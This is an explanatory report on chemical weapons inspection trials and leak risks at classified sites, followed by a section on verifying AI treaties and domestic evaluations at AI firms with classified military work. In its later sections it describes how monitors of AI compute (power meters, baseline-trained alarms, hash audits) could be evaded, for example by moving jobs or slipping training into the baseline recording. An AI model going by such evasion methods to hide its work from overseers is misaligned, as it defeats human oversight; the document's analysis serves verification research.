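| Britain, six trials over two years, completed in 1990 | Government sites, including a nuclear weapon store and a site that made nuclear weapon parts | Challenge inspection of secret places |
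| France, June 1990 | An army ammunition depot | Challenge inspection of a site that was "not particularly sensitive" |
| Canada, reported in August 1990 | Merck Frosst's pharmaceutical site in Quebec | Inspection of how a plant uses a Schedule 2 chemical |

The French trial lasted two days, and its report concluded that more trials were necessary. Britain ran trials much more extensively. A minister told Parliament in June 1989 that it had a comprehensive program of trials at military facilities (Hansard (1989)). The United Kingdom's *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), a 25-page paper, analyzed the results for the Geneva conference. Two joint trials with Germany and a set of trials at civil chemical plants followed. Their 1991 reports appear in CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*.

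The United States had held at least two trial exercises by June 1990, when it sent the conference a report on the second (United States (1990)). That August, American and Soviet negotiators reached a preliminary agreement to hold two joint trial challenge inspections, according to a news chronology printed with Cooper's article. By 2002, at least eight countries, including the United States, had held trial challenge inspections, and OPCW staff had taken part in some of them.

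There seems to be no public account of a trial at an American contractor's classified plant or inside a special access program. The closest case is the trial at the British building where staff worked on nuclear weapon parts. The building's secrets were probably at least as sensitive as most contractors', but the government owned the site and had no competing customers to consult.

### Can inspectors get the facts without the secrets?

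West Germany's trial shows most clearly that they sometimes can. Five government experts played the inspectors and spent a day at a plant inside a large chemical complex. The plant made a Schedule 2 chemical for only a few weeks a year and could switch to another product within a week. The inspectors had to check how much of the chemical the company had made and whether the plant was making anything on Schedule 1.

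According to the report to the Conference on Disarmament (1989), the two sides had agreed in advance on two levels of secrecy. The inspectors could read the production and sales figures, but these stayed locked up at the plant and did not appear in the inspectors' report. The company withheld the temperature, pressure, additives and duration of the reaction, because these would have revealed its method and were not needed for the check. Staff covered those entries when the inspectors read the plant's operating diary, and also covered the names of suppliers and customers on receipts.

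To look for Schedule 1 chemicals, the inspectors mixed samples from around the plant and had the company's laboratories test the mixture for phosphorus, arsenic, sulfur, chlorine and aromatic compounds. Management had told them that the plant's materials for this product contained none of these, so a positive result would have been suspicious, and the inspectors could learn nothing about the recipe from a negative one. The tests found no trace of Schedule 1 chemicals, and the declared quantities matched the records within the technical margin of error.

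The test for elements would be of little use at a plant that lawfully handled phosphorus or chlorine. The inspectors also relied on the company's laboratories, though they watched the work throughout. The West German report warned that the company could make the same chemical elsewhere in a large complex, and that its confidence in the paper records did not extend to smaller firms or isolated production units. In a big chemical business, many departments record the same material, so a false figure is hard to sustain. A classified workshop whose records only a few people may see is more like an isolated unit.

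Real inspections use much the same approach. At American Schedule 2 sites, BIS tells companies to prepare a material balance, a set of accounts for the chemical covering the current year and the previous three:

opening stock + amount produced = amount transferred + closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 12 tons of a chemical, produces 100, ships 97 and ends with 14. It has 112 tons to account for, but its shipments and closing stock total 111. The company has to explain the missing ton, perhaps as waste or as residue left in drums. Inspectors usually ask for selected batch records to check the summary. They learn the plant's output but do not need to learn how it makes the chemical.

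It is harder to show inspectors a fact without revealing a secret when both concern the same object. This was the case at the British nuclear weapon store, where some of the bunkers the inspectors chose contained masked nuclear weapons. Cooper judged that letting the inspectors choose bunkers freely had effectively shown them that none held chemical weapons. He added that portable instruments, which the team did not yet have, would have made it fairly simple to show that the weapons' payloads were not chemical. The trial therefore did not test whether an instrument could show this without also revealing something about the warhead.

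### Can a site get ready in time?

The West German company had plenty of time to prepare. The inspectors sent a list of questions, visited on January 24 to agree on the procedures, and returned 16 days later. According to the report, this preparation let the inspectors finish in one day. A facility facing a challenge inspection gets no preliminary visit and much shorter notice.

The British trials are better evidence on challenge inspections. They suggest that practice helps, since the hosts devised random selective access only after the early trials had frustrated the inspectors. Cooper thought hosts could be relaxed enough to offer such access only if they had planned for it at each sensitive site.

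Britain kept practicing after the Convention took effect. In June 1999 it held the latest in a series of exercises simulating the arrival of a challenge inspection, and a defense minister called the exercise successful (Hansard (1999)). At Tucker's workshop, the British official John Walker drew on this work in advising hosts to find answers they don't know instead of guessing, meet the inspectors twice a day to deal with problems, and use the paperwork that domestic law already requires as evidence. He also warned hosts against seeming too helpful, because inspectors became suspicious and felt they were being led.

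Much less is public about the Defense Department's own exercises. The workshop's criticism of the briefings at American military sites suggests that attitude was a bigger problem than lack of time, because staff can write a useful briefing and have security officials clear it long before anyone announces an inspection.

The trials probably made preparation look easier than it would be, because they all used teams of about ten inspectors, while a large site might receive 30 and need far more escorts. Language barriers can also undo good preparation, since inspectors may miss part of an innocent explanation. In a mock challenge inspection in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75 percent of what they heard.

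Even companies with years to prepare for routine inspections keep having the same difficulties, according to BIS. Many of these concern boundaries and records:

- If the declared site is only part of a larger complex, inspectors may expect to see the whole complex. BIS suggests giving the declared part its own name in the declaration.
- Inspectors want official proof of who owns the site, such as a permit, license or tax document.
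- They check the codes that describe the site's products, for which safety data sheets can serve as evidence.
- The opening tour by vehicle normally gives them a view of every area on the site, including plants with nothing to declare.

Finding ownership papers and reconstructing three years of chemical accounts is not difficult, but a company that has to do this after receiving notice of an inspection will have little time left to protect its classified work.

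### How much has leaked?

Fear of leaks dominated the American debate about the Convention in the 1990s. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Effects on the U.S. Chemical Industry* (1993), the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science and technology, found that major chemical companies supported the treaty but worried that inspections would expose them to industrial espionage. The multinational inspection teams could include nationals of political adversaries and economic competitors, who might be tempted to collect more information than they needed.

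OTA thought the loss of trade secrets would depend on how often inspectors visited, what they already knew, whether they intended to steal anything, and whether someone would pay well for it. Because spies had many other ways to get these secrets, it concluded that inspections "may only marginally increase the threat", and that companies could manage it by preparing carefully. It recommended that the government help them identify sensitive technology and hold mock inspections at commercial plants.

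The other dispute was about constitutional rights. OTA warned that companies might go to court to keep foreign inspectors out, and that the resulting delays could seriously embarrass the government. It advised Congress to settle the question in the law that put the treaty into effect.

The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (September 1996) recommended approving the treaty with 7 conditions and 11 declarations, but senators were still divided, and the report printed separate majority and minority views. In its summary of the treaty, the committee noted that the OPCW must avoid undue intrusion into a country's chemical activities and that its inspectors may not reveal information unrelated to a violation. These rules do much less to stop an inspector who is secretly working for a competitor or a spy agency than to restrain an honest one.

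Most of OTA's predictions have held up reasonably well:

| OTA's view in 1993 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Convention would probably take effect in early 1995 | It took effect in April 1997 |
| Lawsuits could cause serious delays unless Congress settled the constitutional questions | Congress passed the consent and warrant rules in 1998, so the United States was late before companies had inspections to challenge |
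| Inspections might add only slightly to industrial espionage | No loss of confidential information from an OPCW inspection of an American company seems to have become public |
| A defense contractor's plant had a fairly low chance of a challenge inspection | There is no public sign that any plant has had one |

OTA reported that the industry hoped for a simple administrative process to settle claims for stolen information. Congress instead gave companies a right to sue, but only after a year's notice.

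The absence of known leaks is encouraging but weak evidence. A company may not notice that an inspector has memorized something useful, and if it does, it may prefer not to tell its customers. The number of American inspections is also fairly small. BIS gives no total in its lessons for companies, but the OPCW had inspected the American chemical industry only 28 times by January 2003. Even if every leak came to light, a true leak rate of 10 percent would produce 28 clean inspections in a row about one time in 20 (0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05). The record to that date therefore cannot rule out a leak rate that would alarm a company with valuable secrets.

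Worldwide, inspectors had carried out 1,228 industry inspections at 859 sites by mid-2007, according to OPCW figures that Thränert and Tucker reproduce. But for years these inspections rarely included sampling and analysis, one of the most intrusive steps. Member countries objected to the cost and logistics and feared for their companies' trade secrets. The OPCW began a trial sampling program in July 2006 and had taken samples during only six inspections by the end of June 2007. Routine inspections may therefore have appeared safe partly because they were made less thorough.

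The member countries also decided to let inspected plants copy the inspectors' notebooks, which helps companies learn what inspectors have recorded. Thränert and Tucker argue that this conflicts with the immunity the Convention gives inspection records and could make inspectors less willing to report a violation.

Defense sites also have a record, though mostly in other settings. By June 1999 Britain had received 28 routine OPCW inspections, 19 of them at defense or former defense sites, and the minister told Parliament that the OPCW had conducted all of them successfully. The Soviet and Russian inspectors at Magna spent 13 years outside a working missile plant without a publicly known leak. According to Cooper, even a team that included a nuclear scientist could not work out what the British nuclear components building was for. That was a fairly demanding test, because a specialist knows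 what to look for, but it was a national exercise, so the inspectors were presumably not collecting information for a foreign government.

How much leakage is tolerable also depends on who bears the loss. A leak rate acceptable for commercial plants could be much too high for a special access program.

### Could a violation hide in what stays closed?

The trials help least with this question because the sites presumably had no violations. The West German inspectors found everything as the company had declared it, and Cooper does not mention anyone planting mock chemical weapons to test the British inspectors. Such a trial can show whether an honest host can satisfy inspectors. To learn how often a dishonest host would fool them, the organizers would have to hide something and count how often the inspectors found it.

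According to Cooper, the hosts shrouded only objects and areas in the nuclear components building that seemed too small to contain anything relevant to the Convention. But they could still have held a flask of nerve agent or a set of laboratory notes, and the limit on zones would also have given a single hidden item a good chance of escaping notice.

The inspections in Syria were a harder test, although they were not challenge inspections and the host was not cooperative. In November 2016 the OPCW's Executive Council decided to inspect the Barzah research center near Damascus twice a year, with access to every building and room. According to Greengarden, the OPCW notified Syria on January 19, 2017 that inspectors would come on January 29. Syria asked for a postponement, citing security, and did not admit them until late February. The inspectors did not see every area on that visit, and the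 OPCW's report did not explain why. After another visit in November, the OPCW reported that its samples showed no scheduled chemicals and that its team saw nothing inconsistent with the Convention.

In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Barzah, which they considered part of Syria's chemical weapons program. Scientists from the center said it had worked on medicines. Greengarden suggests that Syria could have kept chlorine there and moved or concealed it during the five weeks before the first visit. Chlorine is not on the Convention's schedules and has many lawful uses, so a test for scheduled chemicals would not have settled whether Syria had done so. Two clean inspections evidently did not convince the three governments, which had their own intelligence, and the public evidence does not establish who was right.

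Participants in Tucker's workshop expected little from challenge inspections for a related reason. They thought that a country with filled chemical munitions in a building would almost certainly keep inspectors out, since a refusal would do it less harm than being caught. They expected inspectors to find at most a "whiff of cordite", meaning a pattern of oddities without definitive proof. They also warned that an inspection could fail if its mandate was too vague or if the two sides could not agree on how much access was necessary.

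An innocent contractor with a real secret also wants to keep inspectors out of one room, and inspectors outside it cannot tell the contractor's reasons from a violator's. Evidence offered in place of access can make the innocent explanation more likely, particularly if the suspected activity would need a lot of space, ventilation or waste treatment. If the suspicion concerns a small quantity of material, a well-prepared contractor can show that it has cooperated and reduce the inspectors' doubts, but it probably cannot prove its innocence.

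### Why has nobody requested a challenge inspection?

A challenge inspection at a secret site would be the best test of all four premises. No member country had requested one by July 2007, according to Thränert and Tucker. Greengarden's 2020 article and the recent handling of the reports from Sudan suggest that this was probably still true in December 2026.

Countries have accused each other of violating the Convention without requesting challenge inspections. By 2007 the United States had publicly accused China, Iran, Russia and Sudan of violations, but it did not request an inspection of any of them. Cuba had accused the United States of violations at its base in Guantanamo Bay and did not request one either. The lack of requests may partly reflect less need for these inspections. OTA expected routine inspections to remove most of that need at declared chemical plants, and the threat of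 a challenge inspection may have deterred some countries from cheating.

Thränert and Tucker put more weight on the risks to the country that requests an inspection. It might have to reveal secret intelligence to justify the request, and the request might seem too confrontational. The inspectors might find nothing definite, which would help the accused country. That country could also retaliate by requesting an inspection of a sensitive site belonging to its accuser. Governments can avoid these problems by raising their concerns in confidential talks. Thränert and Tucker also blame the American law that lets the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds, because other countries could demand the same right.

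Fear of an empty result explains the American decision not to request an inspection of Barzah better than fear of confrontation or a wish to protect intelligence. Inspectors had recently been there twice and found nothing. Fear of confrontation is a poor explanation because the United States was willing to bomb the site, and protecting intelligence is a weak one because the three governments publicly identified their targets. But the airstrikes were a response to a chemical attack on the town of Douma, and an inspection would not have served the same purpose. Greengarden argues that the United States should have requested one anyway.

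In less violent disputes, retaliation may matter more. An accused country could respond by naming some of the many classified military sites and contractor plants in the United States. This threat would deter American officials less if they were fully confident that managed access would protect these places. Their reluctance might therefore suggest some private doubt that prepared sites can protect their secrets, but it could just as easily come from the other risks.

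Thränert and Tucker argue that the longer the mechanism goes unused, the harder it becomes politically for a country to invoke it. They recommend more trial inspections to keep the OPCW's inspectors in practice. They also suggest starting with a modest request, for example to clarify whether a country should have declared a particular plant.

Because there has never been a challenge inspection, one at any particular contractor's plant looks very unlikely. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have never happened, puts the chance of at least one event in the next m years, after n years without any, at m / (n + m + 1). After 29 full years without a challenge inspection, the chance of at least one anywhere in the world in the next ten years is 10/40, or 25 percent. If any such inspection would be the only one that decade, would have an even chance of being aimed at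 a cleared American facility, and was equally likely to target any of the 12,500 or so facilities, the chance for each facility would be about 1 in 100,000 over the decade.

The Tarn Valley example assumed a 1 in 500 chance of inspection, which now looks reasonable only for a plant that a foreign government has a particular reason to suspect. A facility that handles toxic chemicals behind armed guards is a more likely target than an office where people write software. The risk to all facilities would change if two governments began accusing each other and requesting inspections.

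## AI firms with classified work and what inspectors would need to check there

Software offices could be among the first places inspectors visit under a treaty that limits AI, though they are unlikely targets for a chemical inspection. No AI treaty with inspections was in force in December 2026. Researchers have published plans for such inspections, and some members of Congress want to put American government evaluators inside AI companies. Several of these companies also supply AI for military work, some of it classified, so they would have to satisfy inspectors and evaluators without revealing how the government uses their products.

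### Who supplies AI for classified work

In July 2025 the Defense Department chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it use AI in national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The Intercept later sued for the contract records, which show a close relationship between the military and all four companies, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

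The military's classified systems at first relied only on Anthropic's models. The company wanted contract terms barring its models from use in mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Defense Department insisted on being free to use them for "all lawful purposes" and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation the company is contesting in court. By September 2026 the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to finish that month, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Users of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military intelligence and targeting product, had already switched to models from OpenAI and xAI.

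A military contract doesn't always involve classified work. The department also offers commercial models to its staff on GenAI.mil, an unclassified service, and Vincent notes that suppliers and security levels differ between classified and unclassified settings. Cloud companies matter too, because they run the computers. In December 2022 the department awarded its main cloud contract, which covers every classification level, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

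Much less is public about the buildings. There seems to be no public list of which AI developers hold facility clearances, at what level, or which have secure rooms approved for classified material. It is also unclear which data centers run the classified models, or how far those computers are from the ones that serve ordinary customers.

### Where the classified material is

A trained AI model consists mostly of a large file of numbers, called weights. A developer can train a model in an ordinary data center and send a copy of the weights to a classified network. The military's questions and the model's answers then stay on that network, and the developer's offices may hold nothing classified.

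The developer might still need a facility clearance, because its engineers may have to access the classified network to install or repair the model. It would then be one of the cleared companies that keep no classified material on their own premises. Hosting an inspector at such a company raises different problems from hosting one at a company with a secure room on site.

| Arrangement | Where the classified material is | What inspectors could find at the developer's offices |
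|---|---|---|
| The government runs a copy of the model on its own computers | A government site | Weights and training records; staff who may know about the classified use |
| A cloud company runs the model in a data center approved for classified work | The cloud company's site | The same |
| Another contractor builds the model into its own product | That contractor's site, a cloud company's site or a government site | The same, though the staff may know less about the use |
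| The developer handles classified data in its own secure room or data center | The developer's site | Classified data, and perhaps a version of the model trained on it |

Maven seems to fit the third arrangement, since Palantir supplies the product and other companies supply the models. A company may also use several arrangements at once. Suppose a developer keeps no classified files but has 20 cleared engineers who spend two days a week at a military base. Inspectors could search its entire office without finding classified material, then learn classified information by asking an engineer about a recent problem at work.

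### What international inspectors would check

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. The paper acknowledges that the political will for this does not yet exist.

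The draft limits the computing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. A company could train a model with up to 10²² operations without telling anyone. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, who would check that the code used only approved methods. Anything larger would be illegal. The upper limit is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computing.

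To enforce the limits, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Each country would declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The declaration would include each cluster's location and, where available, the chips' serial numbers. The country would have to update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

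Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure power and heat, or rerun a declared piece of work to see whether they got the same result. They could also measure network traffic, because training with 2025 methods requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does. Scher and colleagues admit that it is much harder to tell whether a finished model is doing forbidden research than whether the chips are training a new one.

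*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, covers a wider range of possible rules. One would bar a company from releasing a model widely until it had been tested for whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. Whatever the rule, inspectors would need to confirm that the model the company tested was the one it had trained, and that it had no other large project in an undeclared data center.

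The RAND paper describes six ways to do this, each meant to work largely independently of the others:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The first three still need a lot of research, and a determined cheat could probably get around current versions. The last three need less new technology, but whistleblowing and interviews depend on how many people know about a violation and how well they lie.

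The table sets out the main checks in these proposals.

| Check | What inspectors would examine | What they would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Registers, serial numbers, racks and transfer records | Does the company have chips that it has not declared? |
| Chip use | Power, heat and network readings; repeated runs of declared work | Are the chips training a new model or running an old one? |
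| Training runs | Code, data and the total amount of computing | Was the training within the limit? |
| Model evaluations | The model's answers to test questions | Can the model do something the treaty forbids or restricts? |
| Staff interviews | Researchers' accounts of their work | Is there a project missing from the declarations? |

Scher and colleagues would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects, and the researcher's own government could supervise. They would also place American and Chinese auditors inside some high-risk organizations, including former AI research companies.

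The draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but makes them much easier to block. An AI inspection would need the consent of every member of a new council, whereas a chemical inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. The council would at first consist of only the United States and China, so the United States could veto any inspection of an American company. If it agreed to one, it would have 24 hours to give access, and officials could check people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. The chemical treaty allows up to 108 hours after the inspectors land and does not let them search people.

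### What the proposals offer classified sites

Scher and colleagues deal with secret sites most directly. Under their draft, sites sensitive for national security could have more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. They expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to resist any monitoring of their data centers, but would still require proof that those data centers were not doing forbidden AI work. The draft has no equivalent of the national security exclusion that the United States kept in its agreements with the IAEA.

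Such an exclusion would be dangerous because a single closed data center of modest size could break the treaty in less than two weeks. By their own calculation, 16 H100 chips would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. At the same efficiency, 1,000 chips would take about 12 days.

The rule on training data would cause trouble for the American government. Before a training run of more than 10²² operations, the coalition's staff could examine all the code and data under supervision. Scher and colleagues say that supervision and access logs should protect classified data, among other things. But these measures mainly help stop people from copying data or passing it on. Under American security rules, a foreign inspector who reads a classified report on a supervised screen has already had access to it.

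The conflict would arise only for fairly large projects. A common rule of thumb for the computing that training requires is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) could be trained on about 17 billion tokens (words or parts of words) using 10²² operations. That is roughly 12 billion English words. The military could adapt such a model to a large archive of classified reports without having to declare the work. It would be more likely to cross the threshold if it used a bigger model, or if the model made many attempts at each task during training, since generating those attempts also takes computing. The coalition could exempt work it considered safe, but the draft's examples are civilian, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

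Other proposals would keep inspectors away from secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends against putting AI data centers on military sites, because inspections there could leak sensitive information. It also recommends separating AI chips from other computers, because a building's total power use reveals little about the chips if other machines also use a lot of electricity. This advice is easier to follow in a new data center than in an existing classified one, where the military may have built its AI service beside the databases the service needs.

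*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would limit inspections to the largest clusters. Inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring equipment. The limit is meant to protect trade secrets, but it would also keep inspectors away from most of a classified site. The RAND paper defines confidentiality as protecting sensitive information, especially models, data and code, from theft and other unauthorized access. This definition does not distinguish a company's secrets from the government's.

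### Evaluators from the American government

The domestic proposals are further along than the international ones, though none is law. On November 19, 2026, members of Congress Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes plans for safety requirements, incident reports and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Targeted News Service reported that a discussion draft followed on December 2.

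*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before their release or internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grew. Most of these powers would take effect only after 18 months.

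Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would use independent verification organizations instead. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has also told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. A private auditor might find classified work harder to examine than a government evaluator would, because the auditor's firm would need its own facility clearance.

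*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes embedded federal examiners with full access to company facilities and models. It compares them to the staff of the Defense Contract Management Agency, who already work inside defense plants and watch weapons being made. The comparison is useful for cleared companies because these American officials routinely work around military secrets. The proposal would also require independent testing of AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions and make contractors report known risks to the government.

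Neither the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act nor the summary by Hashim and colleagues mentions security clearances or classified sites. Evaluators without clearances could test the version of a model that a company sells to the public, but perhaps not the version it prepares for the military. That could leave a serious gap, because the military may want a model with fewer restrictions, and testing the public version would reveal little about which requests such a model would carry out. The Defense Department asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

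### Why an American official can get a clearance and a foreign inspector usually cannot

An evaluator from the Commerce Department works for the government that owns the secrets. That government can investigate the evaluator's background, require a nondisclosure agreement, and prosecute a leak in its own courts. If Congress gave evaluators a legal duty to test military models, that duty would support their claim to a need-to-know. Export controls would not block an evaluator who was an American citizen.

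A clearance takes time to obtain and would not give an inspector access to everything. The officials who run a special access program, for example, might resist letting in an inspector from another department, and Congress would probably have to specify who settles such disputes.

A foreign inspector cannot hold an ordinary clearance, which is only for American citizens. Inspectors would not qualify for the limited authorization available to foreigners either, because they would not be working on a classified contract. The government also has to judge whether a person will be loyal to the United States when their own country wants something else, a test that makes little sense for an inspector sent by China to protect China's interests.

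The United States shares some secrets with allies, so a British inspector might see more than a Chinese inspector would. But if the treaty is meant to reassure China, a report from a British inspector or an American evaluator that a locked room contained nothing forbidden would do little to help, because China has the least reason to believe the people who can most easily enter the room.

### What a visit could expose, and who owns it

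As at any cleared plant, the company may reveal its own secrets but not the government's. At an AI company, the files containing the two kinds of secrets can be nearly identical and stored together.

| Information | How a visit could expose it | Whose it usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone copies the file to a storage device or sends it over a network | The company's, but the government controls the release of a version that contains classified information |
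| Training methods | Inspectors read code, data lists and records of past experiments, or interview researchers | The company's, apart from methods developed under a contract that restricts them |
| Customer identity | Names appear on racks, invoices, calendars or project lists | The company's and the customer's, unless the relationship is classified |
| The classified use | Inspectors see questions, answers, test results or the data used to adapt the model | The government's |
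| Security layout | Inspectors see cameras, guard posts, locks and network diagrams | The company's for ordinary security; the government's where it has classified the details |

Weights are the company's most valuable product, but they are too large for an inspector to memorize. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors to take storage devices or data out of a training site, which addresses this risk fairly directly. Training methods are harder to protect because a researcher on the inspection team could remember the one change that made a competitor's training twice as efficient and write it down after leaving the site.

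A company that adapts its commercial model for the military may be unable to let inspectors test the result, even if it owns the underlying technology. Suppose the company sells a model to the public and trains a second copy on classified reports. The second copy may be able to repeat parts of those reports, so the government would probably classify its weights. The company could then let an inspector test the first copy but not the second. An inspector who obtained both copies might also compare them to learn what the extra training was for.

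Harmless-looking measurements could also reveal the classified use. If a data center serves one military command, hourly power readings may show when the command is busy, and a sudden rise on a Saturday night could warn a rival of an operation. Similarly, if a military model scores unusually well on questions about finding submarines, its test results suggest why the Navy bought it.

The journalist Patrick Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures. An inspector who asks how a company keeps a model under control could therefore be asking about a government secret, even at a company with no military customers.

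## Which inspection practices would work at an AI firm

Foreign inspectors began working beside an American defense plant in 1988, and other contractors have hosted them since. This gives some reason to think that AI firms could do the same. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Contractors have hosted inspectors close to classified work, with no publicly known leak.
2. The methods they used depend on features that AI sites share.
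3. So AI firms with classified work could host inspectors too.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a case study by Mauricio Baker, makes an early version of this argument. Baker concluded that checking AI would not have to be harder than the problems nuclear inspectors had already managed, as long as governments prepared ways to check hardware without exposing secrets and an initial, incomplete inspection system that they could extend quickly once there was political will.

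The first premise is weaker than it looks, because an unnoticed leak leaves no public record. The second is only partly true. An AI data center is a large building with a fence, a few doors and expensive equipment that had to be bought and delivered. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that these features make computing hardware easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

A banned missile is an object, but a banned training run is a temporary use of chips that may serve ordinary customers an hour later. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) note in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that sarin has no civilian use, whereas one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. A training run also leaves less evidence. A scrubbed chemical reactor may still hold traces of nerve agent, but once staff delete the files, the chips hold no physical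 trace that an inspector could sample.

Inspectors who arrive a week late may find nothing, so AI sites need instruments that run continuously. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that international bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other. They recommend continuous monitoring for AI, backed by visits when a reading looks wrong.

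### Six practices and their AI equivalents

| Practice at a plant | Nearest equivalent at an AI site | Stage of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shrouding | Covered racks with a power meter outside | Covers exist; researchers have tested meters on single chips and in simulations |
| Logging off screens | Sealed job records that a trusted computer re-runs | Mostly a proposal |
| Yes-or-no chemical analysis | A device that reports only whether the work broke a rule | Laboratory test on one chip |
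| Random selection of buildings | Random selection of racks or job records | Possible now for racks; a design for records |
| Exit monitoring | Speed limits and recorders on network connections | Some limits in use; recorders are prototypes |
| Size thresholds | Chip counts | Possible now, if the host gives access |

Covering a rack hides its labels, cables and chips, but not its use of electricity. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training came when the chip updated the model's weights.

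An inspector can therefore still get the necessary information from a covered rack, much as a START inspector could measure a missile stage with its cover on. But the probe may also reveal information the host wants to protect. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which outsiders used physical signals to recover a model's design and even its users' text. A slower meter farther from the chips would collect much less. In simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), two readings a second were enough to detect training at a whole facility, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp's equipment took ten million.

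Logging off screens works badly at an AI firm because the code and job records on them may be the only evidence in the office. At a chemical plant, logging off hides the recipe, but inspectors can still see the reactor. An AI firm could instead keep its records sealed and let a computer check them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes re-running part of a declared job in a data center that both countries trust, without revealing the job's sensitive details. It estimates that such a data center would take one to six years to develop.

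Progress since then has been uneven. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarizes a review by Amodo, a company that builds test equipment for this research. The review found that the algorithms for re-running jobs had advanced considerably, but the security of the computers that would re-run them was not on track, and nobody had started trying to defeat the method. For a classified job, the American government would also have to send its data to a building that a rival helps to control, which it would probably refuse to do however good the security was.

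A yes-or-no device is more promising. The OPCW's blinded analyzer looks for chemicals on a list. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the reverse approach, in which software learns how a chip's power supply behaves during permitted work and raises an alarm at anything else. On one H200 chip, the software caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had mixed in with ordinary work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That rate is good for one chip, but across 1,728 chips with a meter each, it would produce almost 200 false alarms an hour.

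The method's weak point is the initial recording of permitted work. If the inspectors leave out a kind of permitted work, the alarm sounds almost constantly whenever the chip does that work, and they notice the mistake. But if the company secretly trains a model during the recording, the device can later fail to detect training. In one test, adding 18 five-second periods of training to the 340 periods used to set the alarm's threshold completely hid one kind of disguised training. Inspectors could guard against this by checking the code during the recording, but they could not check the code of a classified system.

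Inspectors might one day get the yes-or-no answer from the chips themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes hardware that would let a developer show that a training run met agreed requirements without revealing the run's technical details. But both governments would have to trust that hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found no single technique could rule out sabotage of a chip by a capable adversary.

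Random selection works for anything the host cannot move after the inspectors choose what to examine. If somebody has tampered with the meters on 10 of a hall's 200 racks, inspectors who examine 40 racks have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. They would do much worse at finding forbidden work, because an operator can stop a job or move it to another rack before they reach it.

Past records are a better target, provided the company cannot rewrite them. Under Cankaya and colleagues' design, the inspectors would receive a hash of all data entering or leaving the data center. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the original. The inspectors could later pick hashes at random, and the company would have to produce the matching data. If a share p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with this probability:

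P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

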